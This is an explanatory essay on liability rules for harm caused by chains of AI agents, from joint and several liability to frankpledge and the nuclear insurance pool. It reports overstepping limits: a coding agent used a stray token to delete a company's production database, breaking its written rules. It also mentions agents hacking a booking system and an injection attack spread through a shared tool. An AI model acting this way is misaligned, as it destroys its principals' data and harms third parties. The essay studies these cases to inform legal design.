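# Collective, joint and vicarious liability for harm caused by chains of AI agents

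## How a chain of AI agents causes harm and what a liability rule decides

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a step towards a goal, carries it out through other software, reads the result and plans again. A *chain of AI agents* is several AI models, agents and tools, often from different firms, whose successive or interacting actions produce one result. When that result is an injury or a loss, liability law determines whether anyone must compensate the victim. Its rules for harms with more than one cause long predate computers. Courts and legislators are now working out how to apply them to software that one company trains, another turns into a product, a third connects to its services and a fourth uses.

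### The PocketOS incident

On Friday 24 April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a post he published the next day, gave this sequence:

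1. The agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential that did not match.
2. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database. To do that it needed an access token, which works as a password for programs, and it found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
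3. The same token also carried the power to delete data. The agent used it to send Railway the command to delete the volume, which held the live customer records.
4. Railway's system carried out the command at once and asked for no confirmation. The backups sat in the same volume and disappeared with it. The deletion took nine seconds.

On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day rebuilding the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails, because the newest backup he could restore was three months old. *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) put the outage at more than 30 hours. Railway recovered the data on Monday, apparently in full, according to *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware,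 2026). The lasting damage was therefore small, but the outage caused a weekend of emergency work, much of it at businesses that had bought booking software and had no say in which model, agent or host it relied on.

### The parties and what each left out

The *model provider*, which statutes often call the developer, trains and supplies the underlying AI model. In the PocketOS incident, this was Anthropic. The *agent builder*, here Cursor, wraps a model in the software that lets it act. A *tool vendor* supplies software, data or a service that an agent calls on, and a *cloud host* runs the machines and stores the data. Railway was both, since the agent used Railway's programming interface to delete data on Railway's disks. The *deployer*, here PocketOS, is the business or person that puts an agent to work for its own purposes. The *user* is whoever types the request, such as an engineer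 on the deployer's staff. A person who runs an agent at home is both user and deployer. The victims were the rental businesses and their customers.

| Role | Firm | What it supplied | Missing safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6, which generated the agent's steps | Reliable compliance with written rules against destructive commands |
| Agent builder | Cursor | The program that gave the model access to files and commands | A working block, or a human approval step, before a destructive command |
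| Tool vendor and cloud host | Railway | Storage, backups, access tokens and the interface that accepted the command | A confirmation or undo period on that interface; a clear warning of how much power the token carried |
| Deployer | PocketOS | The task, its own written rules and the machine the agent searched | A token with narrow powers, kept out of the agent's reach; a recent backup in a separate place |

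Most of this table relies on accounts from two interested parties, who disagree on one point. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Railway's Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, listed narrower kinds of token that PocketOS could have chosen, though he conceded that the steps for creating a token steered people towards one with more access than they needed. They agree on two more important points. The token had full access, and the interface deleted data immediately, whereas Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to reverse a deletion. In *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), a product notice of 1 May, Railway extended the same 48 hours to the interface and gave the incident as the reason. Railway shipped this safeguard within a week, so it was probably not expensive.

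Crane also published what he called the agent's confession, a text in which the agent listed the rules it had broken. The text supports his claim that written rules were in place, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did. A language model will produce a plausible account of its own reasoning on request, and that account need not be true (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026, *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*). Brinsa, a consultant, notes in the essay *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (2026) that the agent broke its instructions but never exceeded the access it had.

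Nobody settled whose fault it was. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway and put off the question of Anthropic's part. Baba Aissa (2026) reported in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* that many people online blamed Crane. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. Each of these positions identifies a real gap in the table, so a rule for finding the one guilty firm is hard to apply to a case like this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly concludes that developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects share responsibility for managing the risks of agents in general, and that none of them can make an agent trustworthy alone.

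One firm can fill several of these roles. In September 2026, Fadilpašić reported in *'I broke something'* that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Anthropic had supplied both the agent and the model. The names of the roles also vary between texts. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the EU's AI Act distinguishes model providers, system providers (roughly the agent builders) and deployers. Reed and colleagues use "deployer" only for the firm in the middle that adapts the model, and call the business at the end of the chain the "user". The claim that "the deployer should pay" can therefore refer to different companies in different texts.

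The agent itself is not on the list. It owns nothing, and Gabison and Xian (2025) note in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* that attempts to have an AI system treated as a distinct entity have failed so far. A person or a company therefore pays any damages for what the agent did.

### Three patterns

The links between the parties matter too. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for Australia's industry department, sorts systems of agents by how much common governance binds them. A link inside one organisation is under that organisation's control, a link between organisations can fall under a contract or a platform's terms, and a link to an agent on the open web may have no governance. The same division works for liability, except that a court will also want to know who supplied the model and the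 tools, not only who governs the agents.

**A chain inside one firm.** Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks the company chatbot to book a flight to a conference. The chatbot sends a booking agent a plain-text request that leaves out the departure airport and cabin class. The booking agent fills the gaps with what is usual for the company's executives and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. Each agent acted sensibly on the information it had, and the error arose in the handoff. Later agents do not reliably catch such errors. Reid and colleagues cite an experiment by Barrak on a pipeline of three agents (a planner, an executor and a critic), in which a flawed initial plan was the best predictor of failure and the downstream agents corrected only a small fraction of the mistakes they received. This pattern is still the easy one in law, because an injured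 outsider has an obvious company to sue, even if another company provided the model.

**A supply chain under contract.** PocketOS is an example, as it was a customer of both Cursor and Railway. Firms in that position can agree beforehand who will bear which losses, but the victim is usually not a party to the agreement. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that contracts divide the risk between deployer and provider but do nothing for the person harmed.

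**Agents of unrelated firms can meet by chance.** Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an Australian case in which a man asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped another person from the class. That person was a stranger to the agent's owner and maker. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was in the same position when OpenAI agents broke into it in July 2026. Reid and colleagues describe a larger hypothetical case, in which an attacker hides instructions in the output of a popular shared tool. Agents at dozens of organisations act on the instructions, and some pass them on to partners' agents, all within hours. Strangers cannot agree in advance on who will pay for such harm, so who pays depends on the rule that the law supplies.

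The contractual pattern probably accounts for most of the disputes that could arise today. When Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups in mid-2026, they found that few organisations deliberately connected their agents to one another, and that companies tightly restricted their customer-facing agents. Consumers are less careful, and their agents already appear as "users" of other companies' services. Axios notes that models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI are gaining access to more websites and accounts. Unplanned encounters between agents should therefore become more common.

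### Three decisions in any liability rule

*Acting with AI* (2026) objects to the tendency in public debate to hold either the person who gave the instruction or the company that built the system liable for AI harm. Tort law, the law of civil wrongs and compensation, has long had ways to divide liability among several parties, it argues. To compare them, it helps to separate three decisions: who pays the victim, who ultimately bears the cost, and whether anyone has to be at fault.

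A liability rule decides **who pays the victim**. This is hardest when the harm is *indivisible*, meaning that one injury has several causes and nobody can divide it among them. The PocketOS deletion had three causes: a command from the model, a token with too many permissions and an interface without an undo. The data would have survived if any one of them had been absent, so no specific share of the loss can be attributed to each.

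Under *joint and several liability*, the victim may collect the whole loss from any one liable party, who may then seek repayment from the others. If a court held all four firms in the table liable, a rental business could recover everything from the cloud host alone. Under *proportionate liability*, also called several liability, each liable party owes the victim only its own share. A host that the court judged 30% responsible would pay 30%, and the rental business would have to seek the rest from the other firms. The same legal system can use both rules. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) notes that Nevada and Oregon generally apply proportionate liability in negligence cases but keep joint and several liability for certain environmental harms.

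Under other rules, who pays depends on a party's position. *Channelling* directs all claims to one designated party and frees the others from liability, as a statute would if it sent every claim over an agent's errors to the model provider. *Vicarious liability* makes one party answer for another's wrong because of their relationship. For example, a courier company pays when its driver carelessly knocks down a cyclist on a delivery round. Under *mutual surety*, the members of a group guarantee one another's conduct and pay if a member defaults, as when ten traders each promise to cover the debts of any one who absconds.

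A firm that pays the victim may later recover some or all of the money from other firms, through contribution or an indemnity. *Contribution* is a claim by a party that paid the victim against the other liable parties for their shares. For example, a deployer that paid the whole award may claim the tool vendor's share from the vendor. An *indemnity* is a contractual promise by one party to cover another's liability, as when an agent builder promises business customers to pay any damages that a court awards against them over its product. A firm that no victim sued may therefore end up bearing the whole loss.

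Both claims are worth only as much as the other side can pay. A party is *judgment-proof* if it cannot pay a damages award in full, and the award therefore only partly deters it. A three-person startup with $100,000 in the bank is judgment-proof against a claim for $1,000,000.

A liability rule decides **whether fault is required**. Under *negligence*, a party is liable only if it failed to take reasonable care. For example, a deployer would be negligent if it left a full-access token in a file an agent could read, when a careful firm would not have done so. Under *strict liability*, a party is liable for harm it caused even if it took reasonable care. The maker of a defective component would have to pay even if it had tested the component thoroughly.

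Whether strict liability or negligence applies to AI agents is unsettled. Gabison and Xian explain that American courts usually apply strict liability to products and negligence to services, and that software has features of both, which courts classify case by case. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. By contrast, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, due to take effect in December 2026, extends strict liability to the makers of defective software and components, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026).

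A legislature can combine the three decisions fairly freely. It could require fault and still let the victim collect full damages from one careless firm, or it could drop the fault requirement and have each firm pay only its share. Two people who both favour "holding the labs liable" may therefore support rules with very different effects.

### A running example

Numbers make the effects comparable. The ones below are illustrative and describe no real chain.

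Suppose a chain of AI agents has a 10% chance of causing a harm of $1,000,000, so the expected harm is $100,000. Each of three firms can take one *precaution*, a costly step that lowers the chance or size of a harm. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions is a real example. The tool vendor has assets of $100,000, and the other two firms can pay any award in full.

| Party | Cost of precaution | Cut in the chance of harm | Expected harm avoided | Net gain |
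|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | $20,000 | 4 points | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| Tool vendor | $12,000 | 3 points | $30,000 | $18,000 |
| Deployer | $10,000 | 2 points | $20,000 | $10,000 |

All three precautions are worth taking because each avoids more expected harm than it costs. Together they cost $42,000 and reduce the chance of harm from 10% to 1%, which leaves an expected harm of $10,000. The total of precaution costs and expected harm falls from $100,000 to $52,000. The best smaller set, which combines the model provider's and the tool vendor's precautions, leaves a total of $62,000.

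The example assumes that the cuts add up, but real safeguards overlap. If Railway's interface had had an undo period, the agent's mistake would have been only a nuisance, and a better block at Cursor would have been worth less. The example also leaves out lawyers' fees and the value of the work the agents do.

For this comparison, a good liability rule is one that leads the firms to take all three precautions. The victim also needs to be paid, and a rule can do well on one of these criteria and badly on the other. The reason for judging rules by precautions comes from the economist Steven Shavell's analysis of accident law, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* applies to agents. When several parties can each reduce the risk, any party with nothing to lose under the rule is likely to spend too little on care.

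A firm looking only at its own money takes a precaution if it costs less than the resulting fall in what the firm expects to pay. If the firm would pay *L* whenever the harm happened, and a precaution costing *c* cuts the chance of harm by *p*, the firm takes the precaution when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*, or *L* is greater than *c* / *p*. The model provider would therefore have to face paying more than $20,000 / 0.04, or $500,000, the tool vendor more than $400,000, and the deployer more than $500,000.

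These sums come to $1,400,000, but the loss is $1,000,000. So a rule that divides the loss among the three firms in fixed shares, whether or not they were careful, cannot give all of them enough reason to take precautions. Under a fault requirement, a careful firm owes nothing. If the other two firms have taken their precautions and the model provider has not, the chance of harm is 5%, and the model provider, as the only firm at fault, expects to pay $50,000. It can avoid this liability by spending $20,000 on its own precautions. This works only if a court can tell afterwards who was careless, which may be difficult in a chain of agents.

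No liability rule gives the tool vendor a financial reason to take its precaution. The vendor has only $100,000, so even at the full 10% chance of harm its expected loss is at most $10,000, and the precaution costs $12,000. A larger award would not change this, because the vendor could not pay it. A firm with more to lose therefore has to pay for the precaution, or insist on it before connecting to the vendor's tool. A firm that would otherwise bear the whole $1,000,000 loss has good reason to do so, since the precaution saves it an expected $30,000.

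## Making a whole group answer for its members: frankpledge and mutual surety

Mutual surety is one way to get a firm as poor as the tool vendor in the running example to take care, because the firms that answer for it have a reason to check it and to drop it if it is careless. Medieval England applied mutual surety to much of its male population in a system called *frankpledge*, and the surviving court records show fairly well where the system had trouble.

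### How frankpledge worked

Under frankpledge, almost every male aged twelve or over, free or unfree, had to belong to a *tithing*, which in most places was a group of ten or more who stood surety for one another.

1. The township, meaning the people of a village as a body, had to see that each man was in a tithing. Most members were unfree, and their lord or his steward could put them into one whether they liked it or not.
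2. One member, the chief pledge, led the tithing and had some authority over the rest.
3. Twice a year the sheriff, or a lord who had acquired the right, held a "view of frankpledge". He checked that the tithings were full and heard reports of offences. Often only the chief pledges came, with a sum of money in place of their men.
4. If a man accused of a crime failed to appear before the king's travelling justices, they fined his tithing. If he had no tithing, they fined the township.

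The tithing had to produce the suspect but did not have to compensate the victim, who received nothing from the fine. A tithing that handed over a murderer had done its duty, even if it had done nothing to restrain him beforehand.

Larger groups had similar duties. When someone was killed and nobody produced the killer, the justices imposed the *murdrum* (murder) fine on the hundred, a district usually made up of several villages, unless the victim's relatives could prove that he was English. The Statute of Winchester of 1285 let robbery victims recover their losses from the hundred where the robbery took place if it did not produce the robbers. *Of Sinners & Scapegoats* (Dillbary and Miceli, 2023), an economic study of collective punishment, describes arrangements in which the injured person sued two or three wealthy inhabitants for the whole sum, and they had no claim against their neighbours.

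Frankpledge was mainly for people who had little for a court to seize, which is also the reason to consider it for a judgment-proof firm. Many of the people with the most property were exempt, including magnates, knights, clergy and many freeholders. A townsman who owned fixed property was also exempt, because the law treated his land as equivalent to a surety. Women were outside the system too, and a head of household answered for his own servants. Parts of the country, including Shropshire and Westmorland, had no tithings.

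### What the court rolls show

The justices enforced the rule. Their rolls record fines on tithings whose members had absconded, and on townships for related failures, such as doing nothing when a man was killed or taking in a man who belonged to no tithing. It is much harder to tell how much crime this prevented, because the rolls show no fine for a tithing that kept its members out of trouble or produced them when asked.

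Suspects fled in large numbers. The historian James Given counted homicide cases in thirteenth-century rolls and found that courts outlawed far more of the accused than they hanged. Courts outlawed suspects whom nobody had produced, so this is a poor result for a system whose one duty was to produce them, although nobody knows how many more would have fled without it.

Some burdens had little to do with anything a community could prevent. At Fosdike a criminal took sanctuary in the church, and the township had to guard the building until the coroner arrived. The coroner refused to come for less than a mark (two-thirds of a pound), so the villagers kept watch for forty days. The system also made money for those who ran it. In 1265 private lords held more than half of Wiltshire's thirty-nine hundreds, and the lords of thirteen of these claimed the right to keep the sheriff out and hold the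 view of frankpledge themselves.

Frankpledge began to decline in the fourteenth century. Royal administration had expanded, lords had taken over many of the views, and people moved about more, especially after the Black Death. Constables working under justices of the peace gradually took over policing. Dillbary and Miceli add an economic explanation, that the fine was often the wrong size. Most members were too poor to be fined enough to deter a serious crime. The chief pledges, men of some means, had to pay when the others could not, so they had a stronger reason to find the offender.

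A single fine on a large group had the opposite fault, because each person's share was tiny. Some southern hundreds covered less than two square miles, but those in Lancashire averaged about 300 square miles, and a villager there could hardly have watched everyone whose robberies he might have to pay for. The historian W. A. Morris, quoted by Dillbary and Miceli, says the tithing's usual fine of half a mark was so heavy in the twelfth century that sheriffs sometimes had to wait a year or more for it. By 1285 it was worth far less, and was no longer enough to make a community capture a neighbour with whom it often sympathised.

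The hundred's liability outlasted the tithings. The Riot Act of 1714 let owners recover damage done by rioters from the hundred, even if the authorities had caught the culprits. By 1936 at least 24 American states had passed statutes that made cities or counties pay for riot damage, and Maryland still has one. Each local taxpayer now bears a very small part of the cost, so this liability works much more like insurance than surety.

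### Why punish a group

The modern theory justifies collective punishment mainly as a way to make group members police each other, and has little to do with collective guilt. Daryl Levinson, a law professor, argued in "Collective Sanctions" (2003) that a state may do well to punish a group because the group's members are better placed than any official to identify, watch and control the person responsible, and the threat of punishment gives them a reason to do so. Richard Posner, a judge and economist, had made a similar argument in 1980 about early societies, where people lived without separate rooms or doors and knew each other's business. Collective liability turned the whole population into informers and allowed fines larger than any one offender could pay.

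Parisi and Dari-Mattiacci (2004), in *The Rise and Fall of Communal Liability in Ancient Law*, asked why such systems disappear. In their model, *N* members of a clan share its wealth equally. A member who wrongs an outsider keeps the whole benefit, while the clan pays the compensation, so only 1/*N* of the cost comes out of his own share. He goes on committing wrongs up to the point where

*u*<sub>C</sub> = *u*<sub>Y</sub> / *N*,

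where *u*<sub>C</sub> is what one further wrong is worth to him and *u*<sub>Y</sub> is what one more unit of wealth is worth to him. In a clan of five he takes account of a fifth of the damage, and in a clan of fifty, a fiftieth. Effort spent on guarding the clan has the mirror-image problem, since he bears all of the cost and receives 1/*N* of the benefit.

Wealth has a similar effect in the model, because a rich clan's members hardly notice the compensation. But if a clan grows and its total wealth does not, each member is poorer and minds a loss more, which encourages care. Parisi and Dari-Mattiacci say the old system held together despite these effects because the chief controlled the clan's property, and so considered the whole loss, and because people had little privacy. Their evidence is a model illustrated with examples from scripture and ancient codes, without measurements of clan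 size or crime, so it shows how communal liability could have decayed but doesn't establish that this is why it did.

The economic historian Avner Greif described a "community responsibility system" among merchants in late medieval Europe. If a Florentine merchant in London failed to pay a debt, a London court could seize the goods of any other Florentine in the city unless Florence compensated the creditor. This gave Florence good reason to pursue the debtor, whom it could find and punish far more easily than London could. A creditor could therefore trade with a stranger as long as he knew which town the stranger came from. In Greif's account, the system weakened as towns and trade grew, partly because it became easier to falsely claim citizenship of another town. An English statute of 1275 barred the seizure of one English townsman's goods for another's debt.

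These cases point to three conditions. The group needs a stable membership, or an offender can leave and rejoin under another name. Its members must be able to see what the others are doing, as villagers could and the inhabitants of a Lancashire hundred could not. They also need some power over one another, up to expulsion. Tithings had surprisingly little of this power. Records show chief pledges paying their lord a few pence to have a man, presumably a troublemaker, moved out of the tithing, which suggests that they could not expel him themselves.

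Collective sanctions can also help create the control over members that they rely on. The economic historians Boerner and Ritschl, cited by Dillbary and Miceli, found that holding a whole city responsible gave merchants a strong reason to form guilds, control who joined and left, and watch each other. *Collective Sanctions in Classical Athens*, however, argues that the Athenians punished groups for practical reasons, but that members watching each other explains only a small part of what they did.

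### What sharing a loss does to care

The main objection to making a group pay is a more general form of the 1/*N* problem, which the economist Bengt Holmström set out in "Moral Hazard in Teams" (1982). Suppose several people contribute to one result, and an outsider can observe the result but not what each of them did. If they divide the whole gain or loss among themselves, no division gives all of them enough reason to make the right effort. Each would need to face the full consequences of their own choice, which is impossible when their shares must add up to one.

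Suppose the three firms in the running example split any loss equally and can all pay. Each firm then bears the full cost of its own precaution but keeps a third of the benefit.

| Firm | Cost of precaution | Saving to the firm if it bears a third of the loss | Saving to the firm if it is charged the full harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | $20,000 | $13,300 | $40,000 |
| Tool vendor | $12,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 |
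| Deployer | $10,000 | $6,700 | $20,000 |

If the three firms split the loss equally, none takes its precaution, and the chance of harm stays at 10%. An unequal split works somewhat better. If the model provider bears 55% of the loss and the tool vendor 45%, both have enough at stake to take their precautions, but the deployer, which bears none of the loss, does not. The total cost is then $62,000, compared with $52,000 if all three take precautions.

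A defender of mutual surety can reply that members of a good surety group can see what the others do, unlike Holmström's members. An agreement to take all three precautions would cut each firm's expected payment from $33,300 to $3,300 plus the cost of its own precaution, for a total of $23,300 for the model provider, $15,300 for the tool vendor and $13,300 for the deployer. Together they would save $48,000, so inspecting each other would be worthwhile if it cost less than that.

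The agreement needs enforcing because each firm would gain by being the only one to break it. The model provider would gain the most, $6,700, because skipping its precaution saves it $20,000 and adds $13,300 to its expected share of the loss. A penalty of more than $6,700 would remove the temptation if the other two firms always found out. If they found out only half of the time, the penalty would have to exceed $13,300. Expulsion can serve as the penalty if membership is worth that much to the firm.

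The case for surety is stronger when one member is poor. If the vendor has only its actual $100,000 and the other two firms split the remaining $900,000, the vendor's precaution saves each of them an expected $13,500. It costs $12,000, so either firm would gain by paying for it alone. But neither would take its own precaution at these shares. Direct liability can secure those two precautions, though not the vendor's.

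### Charging every member the full harm

In 1988 the economist Kathleen Segerson proposed a way around the sharing problem for pollution that cannot be traced to its source. When many farms drain into one lake, for example, a regulator can measure the pollution in the water but not the runoff from each field. Her solution was to charge every farm based on the total pollution, at a rate equal to the full damage from each extra unit. A farm that cuts its own runoff then saves the full value of the cut, and the regulator does not need to know how much each farm contributed.

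In the running example, each firm would owe $1,000,000 if the harm occurred. The last column of the table shows that each would save more by taking care than the precaution costs. If the firms can pay, they take all three precautions, and no court has to trace anything.

The drawback is that the three firms together pay $3,000,000 for a loss of $1,000,000. Civil liability does not normally exceed the harm, as Dillbary and Miceli point out, so the charge would have to be a tax or a fine rather than an ordinary damages award. They reach a similar result for crime. If an unknown person in a crowd of 200 breaks a $500 window, fining all 200 people $500 each gives the right deterrent, and so does fining 50 of them, chosen at random, $2,000 each. Either way, the authorities collect $100,000.

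Overcharging can shut down worthwhile chains and gives firms a reason to hide accidents. With all three precautions in place, the harm still has a 1% chance of occurring, so the firms expect to pay $30,000 between them, on top of the $42,000 for precautions. A chain whose work is worth $60,000 more than its other costs would shut down, even though the true cost of its precautions and remaining harm is only $52,000. A government could correct this by paying each firm a fixed sum of about $6,700 whether or not an accident happened. The incentive to hide accidents would be harder to correct. The firms would save $3,000,000 by hiding a $1,000,000 harm, so they could offer the victim twice the loss in exchange for silence and still save money.

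The larger charge still does not change the behavior of a vendor with only $100,000, but it gives both of the other firms, rather than just one, enough reason to pay for the vendor's precaution.

*The Case Against Collective Liability* (Dillbary, 2021) argues that group liability can lead people who know the culprit to keep quiet, lie or plot with others to lie. *Incentivized Torts* (Dillbary, Metcalf and Stoddard, 2021) found in laboratory experiments that it could even encourage harmful acts. Frankpledge offers a partial answer to concealment, since a tithing that produced the suspect paid no fine. A modern version could charge the whole group only if it failed to produce the records that show whose agent did what. Suppose that, in a group of three firms, the culprit owes $1,000,000 if the group identifies it, and each firm owes $1,000,000 if the group does not. Silence then costs the two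 innocent firms $1,000,000 each and saves the culprit nothing. If the three firms instead split a single $1,000,000 loss equally when no one was identified, the culprit would save about $667,000 by staying hidden, and the others would have to notice and prove what it had done.

### Fairness to the innocent

A group sanction by design penalises people for things they did not do, so better administration will not remove the problem. If the model provider and the deployer take every reasonable precaution and the vendor causes the harm anyway, all three pay. Dillbary and Miceli, who set out the logic of group punishment but say they do not recommend it, think that officials habitually ignore or underestimate the burden on innocent members, especially where the group has little influence. One of their examples is 2018 Danish legislation for neighbourhoods with many residents of non-Western origin,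 which allows the eviction of a whole family when one member commits a crime.

Group liability is easier to justify for a company than for an evicted family or a twelve-year-old villager, because a company loses money rather than its home, can insure against the loss, and may have joined the group for the business that membership brings. A vendor that agrees to answer for its partners and prices the risk into its contracts has little to complain about when it has to pay. This justification depends on consent, so it fails for a small firm that learns after the accident that somebody else's agent had called its tool, and it is weak for a firm that cannot do business in its market without joining.

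A defence for careful members would remove much of the unfairness, but a court would then have to establish who had been careful. The group sanction was attractive mainly because it made that inquiry unnecessary.

### The nuclear industry's mutual pool

The American nuclear industry has lived with a form of mutual surety for half a century. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to make sure that victims of a reactor accident would be paid and that companies would still be willing to build reactors. It added the mutual element in 1975. The scheme has two layers:

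- The operator of each large reactor site buys the first $500 million of liability cover from insurers.
- If an accident costs more than that, the operators of all large reactors contribute, wherever the accident happened. Each owes up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a 5% surcharge for legal costs, with a limit of about $24.7 million a year.

This second payment is a *retrospective premium*, an insurance premium that falls due only after the loss. With about 95 reactors in the scheme, the two layers provide a little over $16 billion. The maximum premium was last adjusted for inflation in 2023, and the next adjustment is due in 2028. In 2024, Congress extended the Act to 2065. No accident has yet drawn on the second layer. The 1979 partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania led to roughly $71 million in claims and legal costs, which the first layer covered.

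The pool is an impressive way to pay victims, but as an incentive it has the weakness Holmström described. An operator whose reactor fails owes the same retrospective premium as one whose reactors ran perfectly, and each of the 95 reactors contributes only about 1% of the second layer. A careless operator has much more to fear from losing the plant or its licence than from the premium.

The industry does meet the conditions for mutual surety, though. Its members are few and known, and they cannot leave and come back under a new name. After the Three Mile Island accident, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams that include staff from other plants to inspect and grade each site. The political scientist Joseph Rees called the operators "hostages of each other", because one more accident anywhere might have shut them all down. This fear probably did more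 than the pool to bring about the inspections. The pool was already four years old when INPO was founded, and an operator's contribution to it was then capped at $5 million per reactor.

Peer pressure among nuclear operators had limits. For years the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) criticised how the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania was run, without much effect. In 1987 the federal regulator shut the plant after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then condemned the company's management in a letter to its board, and the top executives left. INPO's ability to discipline a member seems to have depended heavily on the regulator's power to close the plant.

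### Surety for AI agents

Three versions of group surety for AI have been suggested or are easy to imagine: a pool of model providers, a registry of agents backed by deposits, and a marketplace that guarantees the agents it lists.

**An industry pool.** The nuclear precedent has supporters in AI policy. Cristian Trout proposed in 2024 that developers of the most advanced models should carry strict and exclusive liability for catastrophic accidents, up to a limit, with compulsory insurance. That proposal centers on each developer's liability for its own accidents. Requiring developers to pay for a rival's accident would go further, and there does not seem to be a well-developed proposal for doing so.

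The leading model providers are few, rich and easy to identify, so they could pay for harm and could not disappear to avoid paying. Monitoring each other would be much harder. A nuclear operator loses little by letting a competitor's engineers inspect its plant, because power stations rarely compete on secret designs, whereas a model provider's training methods and safeguards are among its most valuable secrets. A pool would also need a way to discipline members, and competition authorities would closely examine a group of rivals that could force one of its members out of the market.

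Without inspection, a pool would make incentives worse. Suppose six model providers shared each other's losses equally. The provider in the running example would save $6,700 by taking its $20,000 precaution, compared with $40,000 if it bore the whole loss alone. Premiums that varied with a provider's safety record would help, but only if someone could measure that record. A pool makes most sense for a catastrophe too large for any one company to pay for, where the main purpose is compensation.

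In a **bonded registry of agents**, an operator would register its agent and leave a deposit, which it would lose if the agent caused harm. Parts of this exist. Alan Chan and colleagues proposed identifiers for AI systems in 2024, so that people who deal with an agent can find out who is responsible for it. ERC-8004, a 2025 standard for the Ethereum blockchain, provides registries for agents' identities and reputations, and lets parties who stake money on the result check the agents' work. None of this makes one owner pay for harm caused by another owner's agent. A deposit becomes mutual surety only if the harm one member causes can use up the deposits of the rest, and that idea seems to have no prominent advocate.

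Expelling an agent from a registry has little effect unless the registry ties each agent to a verified person or company, because an operator can create a new agent in seconds. The merchant who claimed to come from another town posed the same problem. Setting the deposit is also difficult, because the tool vendor needs more than $400,000 at stake before its precaution is worth the cost, and it has only $100,000. A deposit large enough to deter it would keep it out of the registry, and one it could afford would deter it only from small harms. Dillbary and Miceli make the same criticism of the deposits that, on some accounts, members of a tithing had to put up. A richer firm could post the deposit for the vendor, and would then have a good reason to inspect the vendor's tool.

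The law could make a marketplace answer for the agents it lists. The marketplace can see which agents those are, record what they do there, set conditions and remove offenders. If it had to pay the whole $1,000,000, it would save an expected $90,000 by requiring all three precautions, which cost $42,000. This avoids the sharing problem because one party faces the whole loss. The marketplace resembles the clan chief in Parisi and Dari-Mattiacci's account more than it does a tithing, since the members do not have to watch each other.

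No one seems to have worked out a proposal for applying this to AI agents either, but a court has done something similar with goods. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a California appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable for a laptop battery that exploded after a third-party seller sold it through Amazon's site. The seller, a Hong Kong company, never appeared in the case. The court reasoned in part that Amazon could pressure its sellers to make products safer, which is close to Levinson's argument for sanctioning whoever is best placed to exert control. A marketplace can exert this pressure only over what happens through it, which excludes cases where an agent finds its tools on the open web.

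A chain inside one firm meets the conditions better than the other patterns described earlier. The firm knows its agents, can read their logs and can switch them off. But it also has the least need for mutual surety, because it must already compensate the victim itself. Agents of unrelated firms that meet by chance fail every condition. Their owners may not know of each other until after the harm, so the prospect of shared liability can't prompt them to monitor each other.

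That leaves supply chains under contract, which vary a great deal. PocketOS was a customer of both Cursor and Railway, but this gave neither supplier power over the other. Railway could see the deletion command but not the instructions the agent had broken, and Cursor had no say in what Railway's tokens allowed. Making them stand surety for each other would have required inspection rights and minimum standards between companies connected mainly by a shared customer. Mutual surety is much better suited to a closed platform that approves every model and tool, logs every call and can cut off a member. Its members could reasonably accept liability for one another in return for access, and the platform could refuse a vendor with $100,000 in assets until a richer partner agreed to act as its surety.

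## Letting the victim collect everything from any liable party: joint and several liability

Mutual surety makes people pay for wrongs they had no part in. Joint and several liability is milder, because it applies only to parties that are liable for the harm in their own right. The victim can recover the whole loss from whichever of them is easiest to collect from, but cannot recover more than that in total.

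### When the doctrine applies

Courts mainly apply the doctrine to concerted action and to indivisible harm. Concerted action means the parties agreed to do the wrong together. For example, American firms that fix prices are jointly and severally liable for three times the damage they cause (Kornhauser, 2013, *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability*). Concerted action rarely fits a chain of AI agents, since firms that connect their products have not agreed to hurt anyone.

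The argument for applying the doctrine to AI agents therefore rests on indivisible harm. Kornhauser explains this with two hunters who fire at a movement in the brush and hit a third person. If either shot alone would have killed him, each hunter is liable for the death. If one hunter wounded his arm and the other his leg, each pays only for the wound he caused. A chain of agents can cause either kind of harm. The PocketOS deletion caused indivisible harm, but if one agent leaks a customer's address and another separately overcharges her card, she has a separate claim against each firm.

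The doctrine does not make anyone liable who would otherwise escape, so under negligence a careful firm still owes nothing, however rich it is.

Hazardous waste law is probably the closest existing parallel to a chain of agents. Under a 1980 American statute, the past and present owners of a contaminated site, the firms that produced the waste and the firms that transported it are jointly and severally liable for the clean-up. These businesses handled the same material one after another, and many never dealt with each other.

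### One award among three firms

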